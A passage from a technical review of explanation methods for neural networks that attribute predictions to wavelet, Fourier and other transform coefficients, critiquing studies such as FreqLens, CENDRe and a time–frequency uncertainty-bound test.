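Wavelets gave a large advantage for photographs and a smaller one for scans, but not for sounds. The advantage for photographs comes partly from the wavelets themselves, since a few wavelet coefficients can hold most of a photograph, as Mallat's example in the first section showed. Adding a few coefficients to a blank picture therefore restores more of it than adding the same number of pixels.

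Adding up the scores at each scale gives a profile of how much a network relies on coarse and fine detail. An ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three versions trained to resist adversarial changes to their input, which agrees with earlier studies that filtered images. But the profile isn't due to training alone. As Kasmi and colleagues reset more and more of a network's trained weights to their starting values, the path-integrated explanations changed less than the noise-averaged ones, which they attribute to untrained networks also favouring coarse scales. A profile is therefore more informative when compared with another network's.

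The path-integrated scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. This also holds for Haar wavelets, which the published proof excludes because they are not smooth, because the inverse transform is linear in the coefficients, and so differentiable, whatever the shape of the atoms.

### Extensions to forecasts and concepts

Kechris and colleagues also explained a forecast by splitting the input to TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, into a trend and a seasonal part. They used a synthetic series with a known trend, so they could check the contribution of each part. For a forecast far ahead, the trend's contribution was 21% too small, while the seasonal contribution was off by 5%.

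*FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds attribution into the forecaster. The model compares the input with 32 cosines whose frequencies it learns, selects eight, and passes the coefficients of each through a separate small network. The eight outputs add up to the frequency part of the forecast, and a residual network that takes the whole input produces the rest. Each frequency's attribution is its term in the sum. As in any sum, this term equals the frequency's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the frequencies could be added.

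They report that the model discovered daily cycles in road traffic, because all five training runs ended with a period near 24.6 hours. However, the model's 32 frequencies start out evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If they span the full stated range of periods, 2 to 96 hours, one starts at 24.3 hours, closer to a day than the learned value. On weather data, all five runs found a "weekly" cycle of exactly 160.0 hours. That is the longest period the model allows, ten times its 16-hour input, so the frequency probably just reached that limit.

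The frequency part also seems to matter little. Removing the top eight frequencies changed the weather forecasts by about 0.000003 on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Removing the residual network raised the error on the traffic data from 0.27 to 3.14. The attributions are exact for the frequency part, but the residual network apparently produces most of the forecast.

*CENDRe* looks for patterns that a network uses across a whole dataset. It groups similar hidden activations into clusters, called concepts, and scores how strongly each concept is present in an input. The gradient of this score, passed through a virtual inspection layer, shows which frequencies make the concept present. For synthetic signals whose classes differed in frequency bands, plots over time showed no pattern, while plots over frequency were concentrated in bands. One concept matched a planted band, and another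 mixed a planted band with frequencies near zero.

For vibrations from faulty bearings, the concepts mostly corresponded to single fault types. The clearest concept had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz in the signal from the sensor at the drive end of the motor. Engineers commonly inspect such bands, so the result is plausible, but removing the band and checking whether the prediction changes would give stronger evidence.

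### The explanation depends on the family

The main objection to all these methods is that the user chooses the atoms. The unit with weights w and input s from the start of this section shows how much this affects the explanation. Its output is 2 in every row:

| Family | Coefficients that receive relevance |
|---|---|
| Samples | Samples 1 and 3, with 1 each |
| Fourier | Frequency 2 and its mirror image, with 1 each |
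| Short-time Fourier, two windows of four samples | One cycle per window and its mirror image, in the first window only, with 1 each |
| Haar wavelets | The first two short wavelets, with 0.5 each, and the first wavelet of length four, with 1 |

All four explanations are correct. The Fourier row doesn't show that the unit ignores the second half of the signal, and the sample row doesn't show that it responds to a wave. The windowed transform shows both, because the weights happen to be one of its windowed sinusoids. For a trained network, nobody knows in advance which family will match the weights.

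The family that concentrates the relevance on the fewest coefficients can give an uninformative explanation. Take a basis whose first atom is s/2, which has norm 1, and whose other seven atoms are orthogonal to it. The signal s has only one nonzero coefficient in this basis, so that coefficient receives the entire output of any network that outputs zero for silence. This explanation is as uninformative as the template f(x)x/‖x‖² from earlier. The same thing happens with the pure tones in the two-kernel example, where a Fourier atom takes the place of s/2.

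Kechris and colleagues reply that choosing a family is part of the question, and that users should base the choice on what they know about the signal. Heart rate, for example, is a frequency, so frequencies are a reasonable choice for it. They warn that a poor choice can produce plots that look clean but mislead. The ranking of families depended on the data in their benchmark of five datasets, where the cepstrum scored highest on three and the Fourier transform on one.

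Wavelets add another choice, the mother wavelet. Kasmi and colleagues found that Haar wavelets emphasised edges and the smoother Daubechies wavelets emphasised texture. Yet their insertion and deletion scores for photographs agreed to eight decimal places across three wavelets. They take this as evidence that the explanations do not depend on the wavelet. But removing the most important coefficients of different wavelets should produce slightly different pictures, so such exact agreement may mean that the test was insensitive to the choice of wavelet.

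### When time and frequency explanations disagree

Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, argue that users should see explanations in both time and frequency, because the two can highlight different features. To detect such cases, they use a discrete relative of the uncertainty relation. If a signal of N samples has N_t nonzero samples and N_f nonzero Fourier coefficients, then

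N_t N_f ≥ N.

To prove this, we scale the transform so that it preserves energy, which gives every entry of every atom magnitude 1/√N. By Cauchy–Schwarz, no coefficient can exceed ‖x‖√(N_t/N) in magnitude. The squared magnitudes of the N_f nonzero coefficients sum to ‖x‖², so N_f N_t/N is at least 1.

Attributions are rarely exactly zero anywhere, so the test uses a version that tolerates small values. Scale the signal to norm 1, and let ε_t² be the energy outside the N_t largest samples and ε_f² the energy outside the N_f largest coefficients. If ε_t + ε_f is less than 1, then

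N_t N_f ≥ N(1 − ε_t − ε_f)².

Rezaei and colleagues compute one attribution over samples and another over frequencies, and insert them into the bound as if one were the Fourier transform of the other. Suppose N = 500, 5 samples hold 99% of the energy of the first attribution, and 4 frequencies hold 99% of the energy of the second. Then both ε are 0.1, and the product of the two counts is 20, which is below the bound of 320. The two attributions therefore cannot be a signal and its Fourier transform. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that they show different features.

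They tested this on synthetic signals in which either a short shape or a dominant frequency, or both, indicated the class. Violations should be common only when both are present. With DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the input with a baseline, they were this common in two of the networks:

| Network | Signal contains | Violations, class 0 | Violations, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Both | 76% | 0% |
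| ResNet | Shape only | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet | Frequency only | 2% | 0% |
| InceptionTime | Both | 78% | 8% |
| InceptionTime | Shape only | 42% | 44% |
| InceptionTime | Frequency only | 6% | 2% |

ResNet's results for class 0 fit the prediction well, but the other results are mixed. Results on real data varied as much. For forecasts of traffic in San Francisco, integrated gradients violated the bound in 79% of cases for one network and never for another. LIME, which is designed to select only a few features, violated it nearly always. Averaging 100 runs of LIME removed the violation in the example shown.

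The gradient alone never violated the bound in any test. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that this is because it has no baseline, but a more direct reason follows from the theorem. The gradient with respect to the Fourier coefficients is the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the samples, up to scale and conjugation, so the two must satisfy the bound.

Most other methods multiply the gradient by the input or its coefficients, and the results are not a Fourier pair even if the network uses only one feature. In the table of four families above, relevance falls on two samples and two frequencies. The product is 4, below the bound of 8, so the attributions for this single linear unit violate the bound. A simpler example is a forecaster that copies the last value of its input. For a pure wave, the sample attribution is entirely on the last sample and the frequency attribution is entirely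 on the wave's frequency. These attributions also violate the bound, although the model uses only one input value and does not detect periods.

In the pedestrian and climate data, the sample scores highlighted the last time step and the frequency scores highlighted one frequency. Rezaei and colleagues infer that the networks used both. But a network that copies the last value would produce the same plots. Changing the earlier samples while keeping the last one fixed would distinguish the two cases.

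Their heartbeat example is more convincing. The sample scores highlighted a shape, and the frequency scores highlighted the signal's average, which differed considerably between the two classes in the training data. A user who saw only the sample scores would have missed a possible shortcut. This is a good reason to show both explanations, even though a violation doesn't prove that the network uses two features. Rezaei and colleagues state that the absence of a violation is inconclusive. Kechris and colleagues suggest combining several transforms in future work.

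### What planted answers can test

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from data in which researchers planted the signal that the explanation should find. Such tests can expose a bad method or a programming error. In the test by Vielhaben and colleagues, only half of the positive relevance from the gradient alone fell on the planted frequencies, and the misprinted formula would also have failed.

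Tests with planted patterns are weaker evidence when a method's answer differs from the planted one, because the network may have learned something else. When the planted pattern was a square, *CENDRe* emphasised its corners, possibly because the network used only part of the shape. The violations for InceptionTime on signals with only a shape have a similar cause. The researchers had added a meaningless frequency to some signals, and the network responded to that frequency at certain amplitudes when probed with pure waves. The explanation therefore described the network correctly even though it didn't match the planted answer. The pink-noise experiment avoids this ambiguity because a separate test confirmed that the network relied on the noise.

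The planted pattern also favours the family of functions that resembles it. A test with planted sinusoids shows that Fourier attribution can find sinusoids, but it doesn't show that a network trained on speech or vibrations uses them.

Finally, these methods can miss evidence from absent frequencies. To classify a signal as containing only the frequencies 5 and 16, a network must also detect that 32 and 53 are absent. Absent frequencies have coefficients near zero, so with silence as the baseline they get almost no relevance, even if the output depends heavily on them. The test scores this as correct. A baseline containing waves at 32 and 53 would reveal the dependence.
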